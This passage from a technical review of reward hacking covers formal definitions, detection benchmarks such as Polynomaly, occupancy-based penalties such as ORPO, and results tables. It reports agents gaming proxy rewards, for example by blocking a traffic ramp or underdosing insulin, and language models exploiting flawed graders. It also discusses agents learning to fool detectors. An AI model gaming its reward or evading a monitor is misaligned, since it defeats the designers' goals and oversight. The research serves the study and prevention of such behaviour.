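| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| At the wall | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 2.60 | 1.80 |
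| End of training | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

At first, the boat can raise its proxy reward fastest by drifting less, mostly circling instead but also racing a little more. This raises its true reward too. Once it stops drifting entirely, it can gain proxy reward only by replacing racing with circling, and it loses two points of true reward for every proxy point it gains. It ends up with less true reward than when it chose at random.

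The true return can start falling at a wall only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy direction and the perpendicular to the wall, so proxies close to the true reward are safer. For the boat, these angles are 60 and 19 degrees. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the angle to the perpendicular never grows as the steepest walk meets one wall after another, so the risk that the true return falls increases with further optimisation.

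To see how common the pattern is, the researchers generated small artificial worlds, including grids, grids with a cliff, branching trees and worlds with random transitions. They made each proxy by blending the true reward with a randomly drawn one. They varied how hard an exact solver optimised, rather than the size of a network. One method was to give the solver a bonus for acting randomly and then reduce the bonus.

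The true return peaked and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. Karwowski and colleagues call the effect "pervasive" in a heading, which is a bit strong for that rate. The percentage also depends on how they drew the rewards, and real designers don't write proxies at random. The comparisons between worlds are more informative. Drops were larger when the proxy was further from the true reward and slightly larger when the agent planned further ahead. The number of states made no significant difference, so there was no sign that larger worlds avoid the problem.

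### Stopping at the wall

The geometry also suggests when to stop training. Let $\theta$ be the largest angle that the designer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues stop at policy $\pi_i$ if the next step would bring too little proxy return for the distance it covers:

$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1},\tilde R)-J(\pi_i,\tilde R)}{\lVert \mu_{\pi_{i+1}}-\mu_{\pi_i}\rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert M\tilde R\rVert.$$

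Here $M\tilde R$ is the part of the proxy that distinguishes achievable policies, and the double bars denote length. The paper's pseudocode reverses the inequality, so this version follows its theorem. For the boat, $\lVert M\tilde R\rVert$ is 2.16, so with $\theta$ at 60 degrees the threshold is 1.87. The first leg gains 2.16 per unit of distance, which is above the threshold. The second would gain only 0.71, so training stops at the wall with a true return of 1.8.

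In the artificial worlds, the rule prevented the drop every time, but it also lost true reward, because it protects against every true reward within the angle $\theta$, including many that would have kept rising. If the boat's proxy had been exactly right, the same rule would have stopped it at 2.6 instead of 3. The average loss ranged from about 10 percent in the random worlds to 44 percent in the cliff world. The median loss in the random worlds was only about 0.1 percent, so a minority of cases accounted for most of the loss there.

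The rule would be difficult to use on something like the traffic task. The designer needs a trustworthy value for $\theta$, and the protection may disappear if $\theta$ is too small. The designer also needs occupancy measures, and estimating them is slow and noisy when there are many states.

The rise and fall also occurs in far larger systems. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes an experiment by Leo Gao and colleagues in which a fixed reward model stood in for human judges of a language model's answers. As training moved the language model away from its starting point, the reward model's score first rose, roughly with the square root of a standard measure of the distance, and then fell.

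### How sharp the transitions are

Geometry explains why the true return can rise and then fall, but not why it would fall suddenly. In the boat example, the true return falls steadily after the wall, from 1.8 to 1, so a sudden drop in a graph of true reward against network size must have another cause.

One possible explanation is chance, because reinforcement learning results vary a great deal with the random seed, the number that sets the network's initial weights and other random choices, and experiments of this kind usually have few runs at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) examined the same problem in language models, where some skills seem to appear suddenly at a certain size. They trained small models from hundreds of seeds and tested whether they could add numbers longer than those in the training data. At many sizes, the results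 fell into two clusters, successes and failures. The most common result jumped at a particular size, but the average changed much more smoothly because the share of successful runs grew gradually.

The same thing could happen on the ramp. Suppose the chance of a network learning to block it is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent at five increasing sizes, and an experimenter trains one network of each size. There is a 57 percent chance that every network below some size will merge and every network above it will block. The experimenter would probably report a threshold at that size, even though the chance of blocking rises steadily, and someone repeating the experiment might well find the threshold at a different size.

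This wouldn't make the hack less real, since each network in the example still either blocks the ramp or merges, and the loss of true reward is just as large. It would change how to interpret tests, though, because a small network that behaves well may do so only by chance. Zhao and colleagues did find a minimum size below which no model learned the skill, but it was well below the size at which most models learned it. Finding out whether the traffic networks follow this pattern would require training many more of them at each size.

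The start of hacking within a training run is just as hard to identify. *SimHack* (2026), which studies how to predict hacking in language models, defines the onset as the first moment the hacking rate reaches one half. It treats the onset as a probability distribution because repeated runs of the same recipe give different onset times. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a single training step as the onset for each run, but adds a range of possible steps because the exploitation it tracks begins gradually.

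### Later runs of the same tasks

The evidence for the hacks is stronger than the evidence for the thresholds. Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents on the proxy reward in the later versions of the tasks, with five seeds for each, and compared them with a base policy, such as a model of human driving in the traffic task. The figures are median true returns, with the standard deviation across seeds.

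| Task | Trained on the proxy | Base policy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.4 ± 3.5 | −2.3 | −0.9 ± 0.1 |
| Epidemic | −29.6 ± 6.9 | −12.3 | −2.7 ± 0.8 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −599.0 ± 1.6 | −72.6 | −43.4 ± 0.8 |
| Tomato garden | 2.4 ± 0.1 | 5.9 | 8.5 ± 0.1 |

In the traffic simulation, the gap between the proxy-trained agents and the base policy is so much larger than the spread across runs that all five runs must have hacked the reward. The epidemic results are less uniform, with a standard deviation of 6.9. That is about what we would see if four runs hacked the reward and one stayed near the base policy, though other patterns would fit too. The insulin row doesn't replicate the original finding, because in this version cost is the proxy and health is the true reward.

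Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the same ramp-blocking in the traffic task but a different hack in the epidemic task. Their proxy-trained agent keeps restrictions high even when few people are infected, whereas the large networks in the original study locked down early and kept restrictions low on average. Both agents exploit the lack of a political term in the proxy reward.

After using preferences between pairs of runs to correct the proxies, they also optimised the corrected rewards for longer than before. Performance held steady or improved in the traffic and epidemic tasks but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task. A reward that looks repaired after a normal amount of training may therefore still contain an error that agents will exploit with more training.

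These experiments don't settle whether larger networks hack more, because they don't repeat the sweep over network sizes. Liu and colleagues (2026) reuse the tasks and also keep one network size per task.

### Whether size is the right measure

Network size is only a stand-in for capability, because a larger network can represent more complicated policies but won't necessarily learn them in the training time available. It might be fairer to compare agents by the proxy reward they earn.

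Recent work on language models shows that larger models can exploit a flawed reward less than smaller ones. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, with a weak model as the grader. All three received similar scores from that grader, but the larger ones scored higher with a reference panel of stronger graders. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models also hacked less, although the largest, a 32-billion-parameter model, still did so 11.9 percent of the time under the better of two reward designs.

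The two sets of results may not conflict. A large language model has learned a great deal about medicine before it is trained on the grader's scores, so it can often earn a good score by answering well. The traffic networks start with no comparable knowledge of driving and learn it from the proxy, so extra size mostly gives them more capacity to find whatever the proxy rewards.

Training against a reward does seem to matter in language models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested leading models in situations where they could score well by doing something undesired. Reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased how often they did so, but letting a model reason longer before answering had only a weak effect.

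## Deciding when a policy has hacked its reward

The informal definition of reward hacking covers the blocked ramp, which is bad by any standard. It doesn't make clear whether the early lockdown counts, or whether a policy counts if it earns slightly less true reward than some alternative. Researchers have tried to define reward hacking precisely in two ways. One definition applies to a pair of reward functions and considers every policy an agent might follow, while the other compares a single policy with a known one.

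### Unhackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Take an environment and a set of policies. A proxy $\tilde R$ and a true reward $R$ are hackable if the set contains two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, whose order under one reward is the reverse of their order under the other:

$$J(\pi',\tilde R) > J(\pi,\tilde R) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi',R) < J(\pi,R).$$

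The proxy and true rewards are unhackable if switching to a policy with a higher proxy return never lowers the true return. An unhackable proxy may still give the same return to two policies that differ in true return.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy reward that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, because any plan that scores higher under it cleans at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, which offsets the loss if the kitchen is left dirty. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner gets one clean room instead of two.

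The robot in this example either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can choose at random, even the two-room proxy fails. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, has an expected score of 0.5 under both rewards. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. The first robot therefore scores higher under the proxy, although the second is better under the true reward.

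This happens with nearly every proxy, and the geometry of occupancy measures, with policies as points and rewards as directions, explains why. Let $u$ and $v$ be arrows of length 1 in the proxy and true directions, with an angle $\theta$ between them. (Only the part of a reward that distinguishes achievable policies counts here.) A small step in the direction $u-v$ changes the two returns in proportion to

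$$(u-v)\cdot u = 1-\cos\theta \quad\text{and}\quad (u-v)\cdot v = -(1-\cos\theta).$$

Unless the angle is zero, the step raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Skalse and colleagues prove that the agent can take such a step whenever the set of policies contains a policy together with all its close neighbours, as the set of all stochastic policies does. On such a set, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

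Considering only a finite set of policies can make a safe proxy possible. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal, or only those that nearly always take the same action in a given state, doesn't help, because both sets still have volume. In a finite set, the policies are separate points, so a reward can tilt a little without reversing the order of any pair. Skalse and colleagues construct a safe proxy by rotating the true reward until two policies tie and stopping before their order reverses. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight in this theorem by requiring that the policies' occupancy measures not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, any proxy that tells them apart either agrees with the true reward or reverses it.

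The agents in the benchmark tasks can choose from a continuous range of policies, so it's safe to assume that practically all of the proxies are hackable. (The theorem itself covers only finite sets of states and actions, which includes the tomato garden but not the traffic task, where speeds are continuous.) In any task, a proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order. In Riverraid, the plane that froze at the start of a level can earn more reward from the "pacifist" proxy than one that shoots its way past several checkpoints and then crashes, even though the frozen plane scores fewer points. Yet larger networks did no harm on this proxy, so hackability doesn't separate the proxies that caused trouble from those that didn't.

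Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking. One problem is that the definition treats both policies in a misranked pair alike. A policy with a low proxy return and a very high true return makes a proxy hackable even if no agent would ever find it. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They make an exception for simple behaviour of this kind, which an agent may learn early and which may lead the designer to trust the proxy. The smaller traffic networks, which merged normally, fit that description well.

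One way to relax the definition is to ignore small reversals. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does this for a related problem, errors in a simulator's dynamics rather than in its reward, by requiring both returns to differ by more than a chosen amount $\varepsilon$. But someone with a trained agent wants to know whether the proxy has already failed, and even a relaxed definition would only describe possible failures.

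### Worse than the base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues start from a base policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}$, and define both a reasonable proxy and a hack in relation to it. A proxy is reasonable if it is positively correlated with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits:

$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}}}\!\left[\frac{\tilde R(s,a)-J(\pi_{\text{base}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R(s,a)-J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)}{\sigma_R}\right] > 0.$$

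This is the ordinary correlation coefficient. The average runs over the base policy's occupancy measure, and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the same measure. Such a function is an $r$-correlated proxy. An agent that trains on it has hacked the reward if it ends up with less true return than the base policy:

$$J(\pi,R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}},R).$$

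The condition on $r$ excludes rewards that nobody would have reason to choose. Rewards learned from data can also meet it. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if the learned reward's mean squared error on the base policy's visits is at most $\epsilon$ times the true reward's variance, then $r$ is at least $1-\epsilon$.

Suppose the base policy divides its time equally among three situations, A, B and C.

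| Situation | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −30 |
| B | 20 | −10 |
| C | 30 | −20 |
| D (never visited by the base policy) | 35 | −100 |

The proxy averages 20 and the true reward averages −20. The deviations from these averages are −10, 0 and 10 for the proxy, and −10, 10 and 0 for the true reward. The average product of the deviations is 100/3 and each variance is 200/3, so the correlation is $r = 0.5$. An agent that trains on the proxy finds situation D and stays there. It has hacked the reward, because its proxy return rises from 20 to 35 while its true return drops from −20 to −100.

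Without D, the agent would have settled in C, with a true return of −20. That equals the base policy's return, so it would not count as a hack. Skalse and colleagues' definition would still have classed the rewards as hackable, because C scores higher than B on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

The correlation of 0.5 depends on the base policy never visiting D. If it spent a share $p$ of its time there and divided the rest equally as before, the covariance of the two rewards would be

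$$(1-p)\left(\tfrac{100}{3} - 1200\,p\right).$$

When 1 percent of the base policy's visits are to D, the correlation falls to 0.22, and at one visit in 36 it reaches zero. If the base policy entered D any more often, the proxy would not qualify under the definition. The definition therefore works best when the base policy almost never enters dangerous places, but then the designer also gets no warning of them from the policy's data.

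Laidlaw and colleagues checked the definition in the traffic, epidemic, insulin and tomato tasks and in a fifth environment, where a language model trains on scores from a small reward model and a much larger reward model supplies the true reward. In all five, the proxy correlated positively with the true reward under the base policy. When an agent trained on the proxy without regularization, the correlation broke down and the true return fell below the base policy's.

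The base policy comes from a different source in each environment. In the traffic task, it is a network that imitates the standard model of human driving. The insulin policy imitates a conventional feedback controller tuned by the simulator's original designers. The epidemic policy imitates a mixture of hand-written rules and strategies that governments used. The tomato policy was trained on the true reward, then had a tenth of its actions replaced with random ones, so it performs well by design. For the language model, the base policy is a version of the model trained on example answers.

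### Good policies, poor policies and the baseline

When the base policy has a low true return, an agent can easily avoid counting as a hack. In the epidemic task, the base policy has a true return of −12.26, and an agent trained directly on the true reward reaches −2.65. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained agents on the proxy while holding them near the base policy, and the best of these reached −10.24. That agent beats the base policy, so by the definition it hasn't hacked its reward, but it has closed only about a fifth of the gap. When they trained agents on the proxy without this restraint and picked the best point in each run with hindsight, the median true return was −9.18. If a policy with that return were the base, the agent at −10.24 would count as a hack, assuming that the proxy still correlated with the true reward there.

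The boat from the previous section illustrates the same point with simpler numbers. Its true reward is 3 for racing, 1 for circling and 0 for drifting, while its proxy reward is 2, 3 and 0. If the base policy picks at random, its true return is 1.33 and the correlation between the two rewards is 0.5 (the cosine of the 60-degree angle between them). A boat that circles forever has a true return of 1, so it has hacked the reward. If the base policy instead drifts 70 percent of the time, circles 20 percent and races 10 percent, its true return is 0.5 and the correlation rises to about 0.7. The circling boat now counts as an improvement, even though its behavior hasn't changed and it still earns only a third of the true return it could get by racing.

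The definition also has no margin for error. In the insulin task, the researchers kept some agents' individual actions close to the base policy's. These agents had a median true return of −73.38 thousand, against −72.64 thousand for the base policy. Under a literal reading of the definition, the typical agent hacked its reward. But the standard deviation across five runs was 8.26 thousand, so it is more sensible to conclude that these agents did about as well as the base policy.

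A low true return can also have causes other than hacking. An agent that never learned to drive will do worse than the base policy on every measure. When Laidlaw and colleagues needed to label stretches of training automatically, they counted a stretch as hacking only if the agent's proxy return was higher than the base policy's and its true return was lower. That seems the better working rule, ideally with a margin for noise.

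Comparing a policy with a baseline is still reasonable despite these problems. A hospital or traffic authority would recognise "worse than what we were already doing" as a standard, and applying it doesn't require knowing the best possible policy. But papers always need to name the base policy when they report the result, and a policy that does no worse than the base policy may still be poor.

### What the measured correlations show

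To test whether reward hacking happens only when the proxy was a bad choice from the start, Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true rewards in their original tasks. For a given network size, they took one snapshot of the agent from the first 1 percent of training and another from when it earned the most proxy reward, and ran each 30 times.

Most of the correlations were positive, including in cases where the agents hacked the reward, so a positive correlation did not rule out hacking. The correlations were lower for the trained agent than for the early one, but still high. The only negative one was for the merging task with average speed as the proxy. The measure was still useful, since the most strongly correlated pairs showed no hacking and the negative pair showed the most.

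The correlation between proxy and true rewards can stay high even after an agent has hacked its reward, because correlation ignores averages. Suppose that situation D in the example is really three neighbouring situations, with proxy and true rewards of (34, −101), (35, −100) and (36, −99). If an agent divides its time equally among them, the correlation is 1, but its average true reward is still −100. The proxy ranks the three situations correctly, though all of them are terrible. Detecting this requires comparing the agent's average true reward with another policy's, as Laidlaw and colleagues' definition does.

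The negative correlation is more of a problem for that definition. Laidlaw and colleagues found that average speed correlated positively with the true reward when the cars drove like humans, but Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation when their own agents drove. If one of those agents were the base policy, average speed might not qualify as a proxy. Blocking the ramp, the best-known hack in these tasks, would then not count as reward hacking.

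### Polynomaly

Both definitions require the true return. Researchers can look it up in an experiment, but in a real traffic system it may be available only occasionally or never. Pan and colleagues therefore set up a detection task, Polynomaly, in which the detector has to recognise a bad policy without seeing the true reward. It is given a trusted policy instead, which people have checked and found acceptable, though not the best possible.

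The researchers built the task by training networks of various sizes on five flawed proxy rewards. They estimated each policy's true return from 5 traffic runs or 32 epidemic runs. One author then labelled each policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous by comparing its true return with those of the others, and they dropped the ambiguous ones. The trusted policies are small or medium-sized networks. The one for merging with average speed as the proxy has a single hidden layer of four units.

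These labels follow neither formal definition, because a policy counts as problematic relative to the rest of the collection rather than to a fixed base policy. Dropping the ambiguous cases also makes the task easier than real monitoring, where someone has to judge those cases too.

The detectors work by comparing actions. The unknown policy controls the simulation, and at regular intervals (every step in the epidemic, every tenth step in traffic) the detector computes what the trusted policy would have done in the same state. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two policies' probabilities for the available actions, the detector measures their disagreement by the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance:

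$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad H = \tfrac12\sum_a\Bigl(\sqrt{P(a)}-\sqrt{Q(a)}\Bigr)^2.$$

$M$ is the average of $P$ and $Q$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. For continuous actions, the sum becomes an integral. The Hellinger distance and the Jensen–Shannon divergence are both zero when the policies agree completely. Suppose that on a given day the unknown policy tightens restrictions with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves them alone, while the trusted policy tightens them with probability 0.2. The Hellinger distance is then 0.20 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.19. The detector reduces all the distances from a run to one score, either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

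Researchers usually evaluate a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen problematic policy higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing yields 50 percent.

| Subtask | Policies | Problematic | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 10 | 7 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured near the merge only | 16 | 9 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
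| Merging, average speed for commute time | 23 | 7 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 | 9 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, no political cost | 13 | 6 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Each detector falls below 60 percent on at least one subtask. When the proxy is average speed, which leads to blocked ramps, both detectors that use the mean do little better than guessing.

The largest contrast is in the epidemic, where the mean Jensen–Shannon divergence does slightly worse than guessing and the range of the Hellinger distance does well. A plausible reason is that going from the loosest of the five stages of restrictions to the strictest takes only four of the 200 decisions in a run. Suppose one policy differs from the trusted one by a harmless 0.1 every day, and another differs by 0.9 on four days and agrees with it on the rest. The mean distance is 0.1 for the first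 policy and 0.018 for the second, so the harmless policy looks more suspicious. The range is 0 for the first and 0.9 for the second, which puts them in the right order. This explanation is uncertain, because a policy that locks down early could also go on disagreeing with the trusted policy for weeks afterwards.

### How much 13 policies can show

With 6 problematic policies and 7 acceptable ones, the epidemic subtask has 42 pairs to rank. A score of 45.2 percent means the detector ranked 19 pairs correctly, and 88.1 percent means it ranked 37 correctly. A detector that ranked the policies at random would get 37 or more right about once in 90 attempts. That would be fairly good evidence for a single result chosen in advance, but the table contains fifteen results, which Pan and colleagues describe as a selection of the detectors they could have reported. One person assigned all the labels,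 and each policy appears in six or seven of the 42 pairs, so a single debatable label could move the score by ten percentage points or more.

Pan and colleagues also report the best F-1 score that each detector can reach. The F-1 score combines precision, the share of flagged policies that are problematic, with recall, the share of problematic policies that the detector flags. These figures look better than they are. In the first merging subtask, someone who simply flagged all ten policies would have a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1, and hence an F-1 score of

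$$\frac{2\times 0.7\times 1}{0.7+1} \approx 0.824.$$

All three detectors have a best score of exactly 0.824 on that subtask, which is the score from flagging everything. The range detector's best scores on two other subtasks, 0.720 and 0.857, are also the same as flagging everything. Choosing the best threshold requires the labels, which a real monitor wouldn't have.

The results indicate that none of these detectors is dependable across tasks. They also suggest that how a detector summarises a run matters more than which of the two distances it uses, since the means of the two distances give identical AUROCs in three of the five subtasks. The results can't establish which detector is best, let alone what false-alarm rate to expect on a new task.

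### Later detectors

A change in actions is only an indirect sign of reward hacking, because a single unusual action may take an agent somewhere the trusted policy never goes, while many others have no effect. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compared action distances with distances between occupancy measures, which reflect where the agent spends its time. They split each training run on four of the control tasks into ten segments and tested how well either distance from the base policy identified the segments in which the agent was hacking its reward.

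| Task | AUROC, occupancy distance | AUROC, action distance |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato garden | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Traffic | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Insulin | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Epidemic | 0.94 | 0.82 |

The occupancy distance was the better detector in all four tasks. This comparison is more convincing than Polynomaly's in one respect, because a fixed rule supplied the labels. But segments of the same run resemble one another, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent segments would. The hacks were also very large, especially in traffic, which makes them easier to detect. The results don't show how well either distance would detect a policy only slightly worse than the base.

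*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) is a larger study that covers other tasks: Atari games, simulated robots such as the half-cheetah, gridworlds and three purpose-built environments. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes, and a combination of six detectors reached a precision of 78.4 percent and a recall of 81.7 percent. Polynomaly has far less labelled data, from only one labeller. However, some of the study's detectors need the true reward, which Polynomaly withholds. One such detector raises an alarm when the correlation between proxy and true reward over 50 steps falls more than 0.5 below its expected level. It could be useful in a laboratory, but it would miss an agent that had settled in the three neighbouring situations around D, where the correlation is perfect.

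Detectors that rely on distance from a trusted policy have a different weakness because they can't distinguish better policies from worse ones. The trusted policy is only acceptable, so a much better policy will probably differ from it too. An epidemic agent with a true return of −2.65 presumably sets restrictions quite differently from a base policy whose true return is −12.26, so a distance detector might well flag it.

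Pan and colleagues suggest that a detector could become part of the training objective, so that the agent learns to avoid whatever the detector flags. They also warn that the agent would then be optimising against the detector, and could earn reward by finding behaviour that the detector wrongly classifies as normal.

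## Keeping a policy close to trusted behaviour

A detector measures how far a policy has moved from trusted behaviour after training. Designers can also use this distance during training, by subtracting it from the proxy reward as a penalty. The agent then departs from the base policy only where doing so raises the proxy reward enough to offset the penalty. Language model developers already use this method when they train a model on a reward learned from human ratings. Laidlaw and colleagues worked out what the penalty should measure, and how large it has to be, for a gain in proxy reward to guarantee a gain in true reward.

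### The lower bound

Subtracting each reward's average under the base policy and dividing by its standard deviation, $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ or $\sigma_R$, puts the proxy and true rewards on the same scale. If the correlation between them is $r$, the scaled proxy equals $r$ times the scaled true reward plus a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder averages zero, has a variance of $1-r^2$ and is uncorrelated with the true reward. An agent can raise its proxy return through either part, but a gain from the remainder does not raise the true return.

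The remainder can contribute much only if the agent spends its time very differently from the base policy. The chi-squared divergence measures that difference:

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}}) = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\bigl(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}}(s,a)\bigr)^2}{\mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}}(s,a)}.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the remainder can add at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$ to the scaled proxy return. Take that worst case away from the proxy gain, divide by $r$, and the result is the theorem:

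$$G_\pi \;\ge\; \frac{g_\pi-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}.$$

Here $G_\pi$ is the agent's gain in true return over the base policy, in units of $\sigma_R$, and $g_\pi$ is its gain in proxy return, in units of $\sigma_{\tilde R}$. The square root is the largest part of the proxy gain that could be spurious. If the right side is positive, the agent can't have hacked its reward.

The earlier example with situations A, B and C illustrates the bound. The base policy divides its time equally among them, the proxy rewards are 10, 20 and 30, the true rewards are −30, −10 and −20, the correlation is 0.5, and both standard deviations are 8.16. If a new policy avoids A and spends that time in C, its proxy return rises by 0.82 standard deviations, of which at most 0.71 could be spurious. The guaranteed gain in true return is $(0.82-0.71)/0.5 \approx 0.22$ standard deviations, or 1.8 points, and the actual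 gain is 3.3 points. If the policy stays in C all the time, its proxy return rises by 1.22 standard deviations, all of which could be spurious. The bound then guarantees only that the true return won't fall, and the actual true return is unchanged.

Situation D has a proxy reward of 35 and a true reward of −100. If the base policy never visits D, the divergence is infinite for any policy that does, and the bound is useless. If the base policy spends 1 percent of its time in D, a policy that moves there permanently gains 1.8 standard deviations of proxy reward against an allowance of 9.7. An agent trained on the gain minus the allowance will therefore stay away from D.

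Dropping the constants leaves the training objective:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

A better proxy needs a lighter penalty, though the penalty shrinks slowly: $\lambda$ is $0.87\,\sigma_{\tilde R}$ at a correlation of 0.5 and still $0.44\,\sigma_{\tilde R}$ at 0.9. (The division by $r$ in the theorem seems to promise larger gains from worse proxies. It doesn't, because the bound can never exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times a factor that is 0.63 at a correlation of 0.9 and only 0.05 at 0.1.)

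The theorem protects against hacking but does not guarantee improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues construct small environments where some policy beats the base policy on both rewards, yet the bound is never above zero. Under the penalized objective, the best an agent can do there is keep the base policy. Experiments are needed to determine whether there is room for improvement.

### Small changes in action, large changes in state

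The usual penalty for language models compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each action, not the situations they end up in. It can therefore miss harmful changes, as in the insulin task, where the proxy penalizes insulin use and the agent learns to give slightly less than the base policy would. Its actions are almost the same at every step, but the small shortfalls add up, and the patient's typical blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range.

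Two policies can have a small KL divergence between their action probabilities and still produce very different outcomes. Suppose the base policy has a 1 percent chance at each step of giving a dose that permanently sends the patient out of the healthy range, and the agent's policy has a 2 percent chance. The KL divergence is only about 0.004, but after a hundred steps the patient has a 37 percent chance of still being in the healthy range under the base policy and a 13 percent chance under the agent's. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted share of time outside the range rises from 50 to 66 percent.

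Halving both probabilities and doubling the planning horizon halves the KL divergence but hardly changes the shares of time. Repeating this shrinks the penalty towards zero while the harm to the patient stays the same. Laidlaw and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that no penalty in a very broad class of penalties on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward. For any such penalty, there is an environment where an agent scores better than the base policy on the penalized proxy but worse on the true reward. Because that environment is built to defeat the penalty, the proof doesn't show that action penalties fail on any particular task.

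The two penalties are the same for a language model that answers a single prompt. The prompt is the only state and the response is the only action, so the response cannot lead the model into a different state. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the penalties to differ once developers train models over long conversations or with tools.

### Chi-squared and KL

KL and chi-squared divergence can each compare either actions or occupancy measures. For occupancy measures, KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}}$ over the agent's visits, while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1.

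Suppose an agent spends a tenth of its time in one situation. If the base policy spends 1 percent of its time there, the ratio is 10, and the situation adds 0.23 to the KL divergence and 1 to the chi-squared divergence. If the base policy spends only 0.001 percent of its time there, the ratio is 10,000 and the contributions are 0.92 and 1,000. The training objective takes the square root of the chi-squared divergence, but the penalty in the second case is still about 32 times as large as in the first, compared with only four times under KL. An agent that has found a high-reward loophole might well gain more from it than it loses to the KL penalty.

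### ORPO

Nobody can write down the occupancy measure of a neural network driving in simulated traffic. The algorithm that Laidlaw and colleagues propose, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization or ORPO, estimates the ratio of the two occupancy measures instead. Each round of training has five steps:

1. Run the agent's current policy and the base policy, and record the states and actions that each one visits.
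2. Train a discriminator, a neural network that guesses which of the two policies a recorded state and action came from.
3. Convert its guesses into ratios, and average them over the agent's visits to estimate the chi-squared divergence.
4. Lower the reward for each state and action according to its ratio:
$$R'(s,a) = \tilde R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\chi^2}}\cdot\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}}(s,a)}.$$
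5. Update the policy on the adjusted rewards with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

The third step works because a well-trained discriminator's estimate of the odds that a record came from the agent equals the ratio. If the agent visits a state four times as often as the base policy, four out of five records of that state come from the agent, so the discriminator will put the odds at four to one.

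Pan and colleagues warned that an agent trained against a detector could learn to fool it. ORPO retrains its discriminator every round, so the agent has no fixed discriminator to fool, but the method depends on the discriminator keeping up with the policy. When Laidlaw and colleagues updated the policy before the discriminator rather than after, the median true return in the epidemic task fell from −10.68 to −11.51.

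### What the penalties achieved

Laidlaw and colleagues compared six penalties on the four control tasks. They also tested the two action penalties on a language model, using a 70-million-parameter reward model as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter one as the true reward. The table shows the median true return over five seeds and the standard deviation, using the best coefficient for each penalty. Traffic and insulin returns are in thousands.

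| Penalty | Traffic | Epidemic | Insulin | Tomato garden | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.38 ± 3.53 | −29.57 ± 6.86 | −599.0 ± 1.6 | 2.35 ± 0.14 | 9.16 ± 0.80 |
| Actions, KL | −1.33 ± 0.05 | −12.20 ± 0.06 | −73.4 ± 8.3 | 6.33 ± 0.11 | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
| Actions, chi-squared | −1.29 ± 0.10 | −12.29 ± 0.05 | −74.8 ± 11.8 | 6.24 ± 0.09 | 16.94 ± 0.07 |
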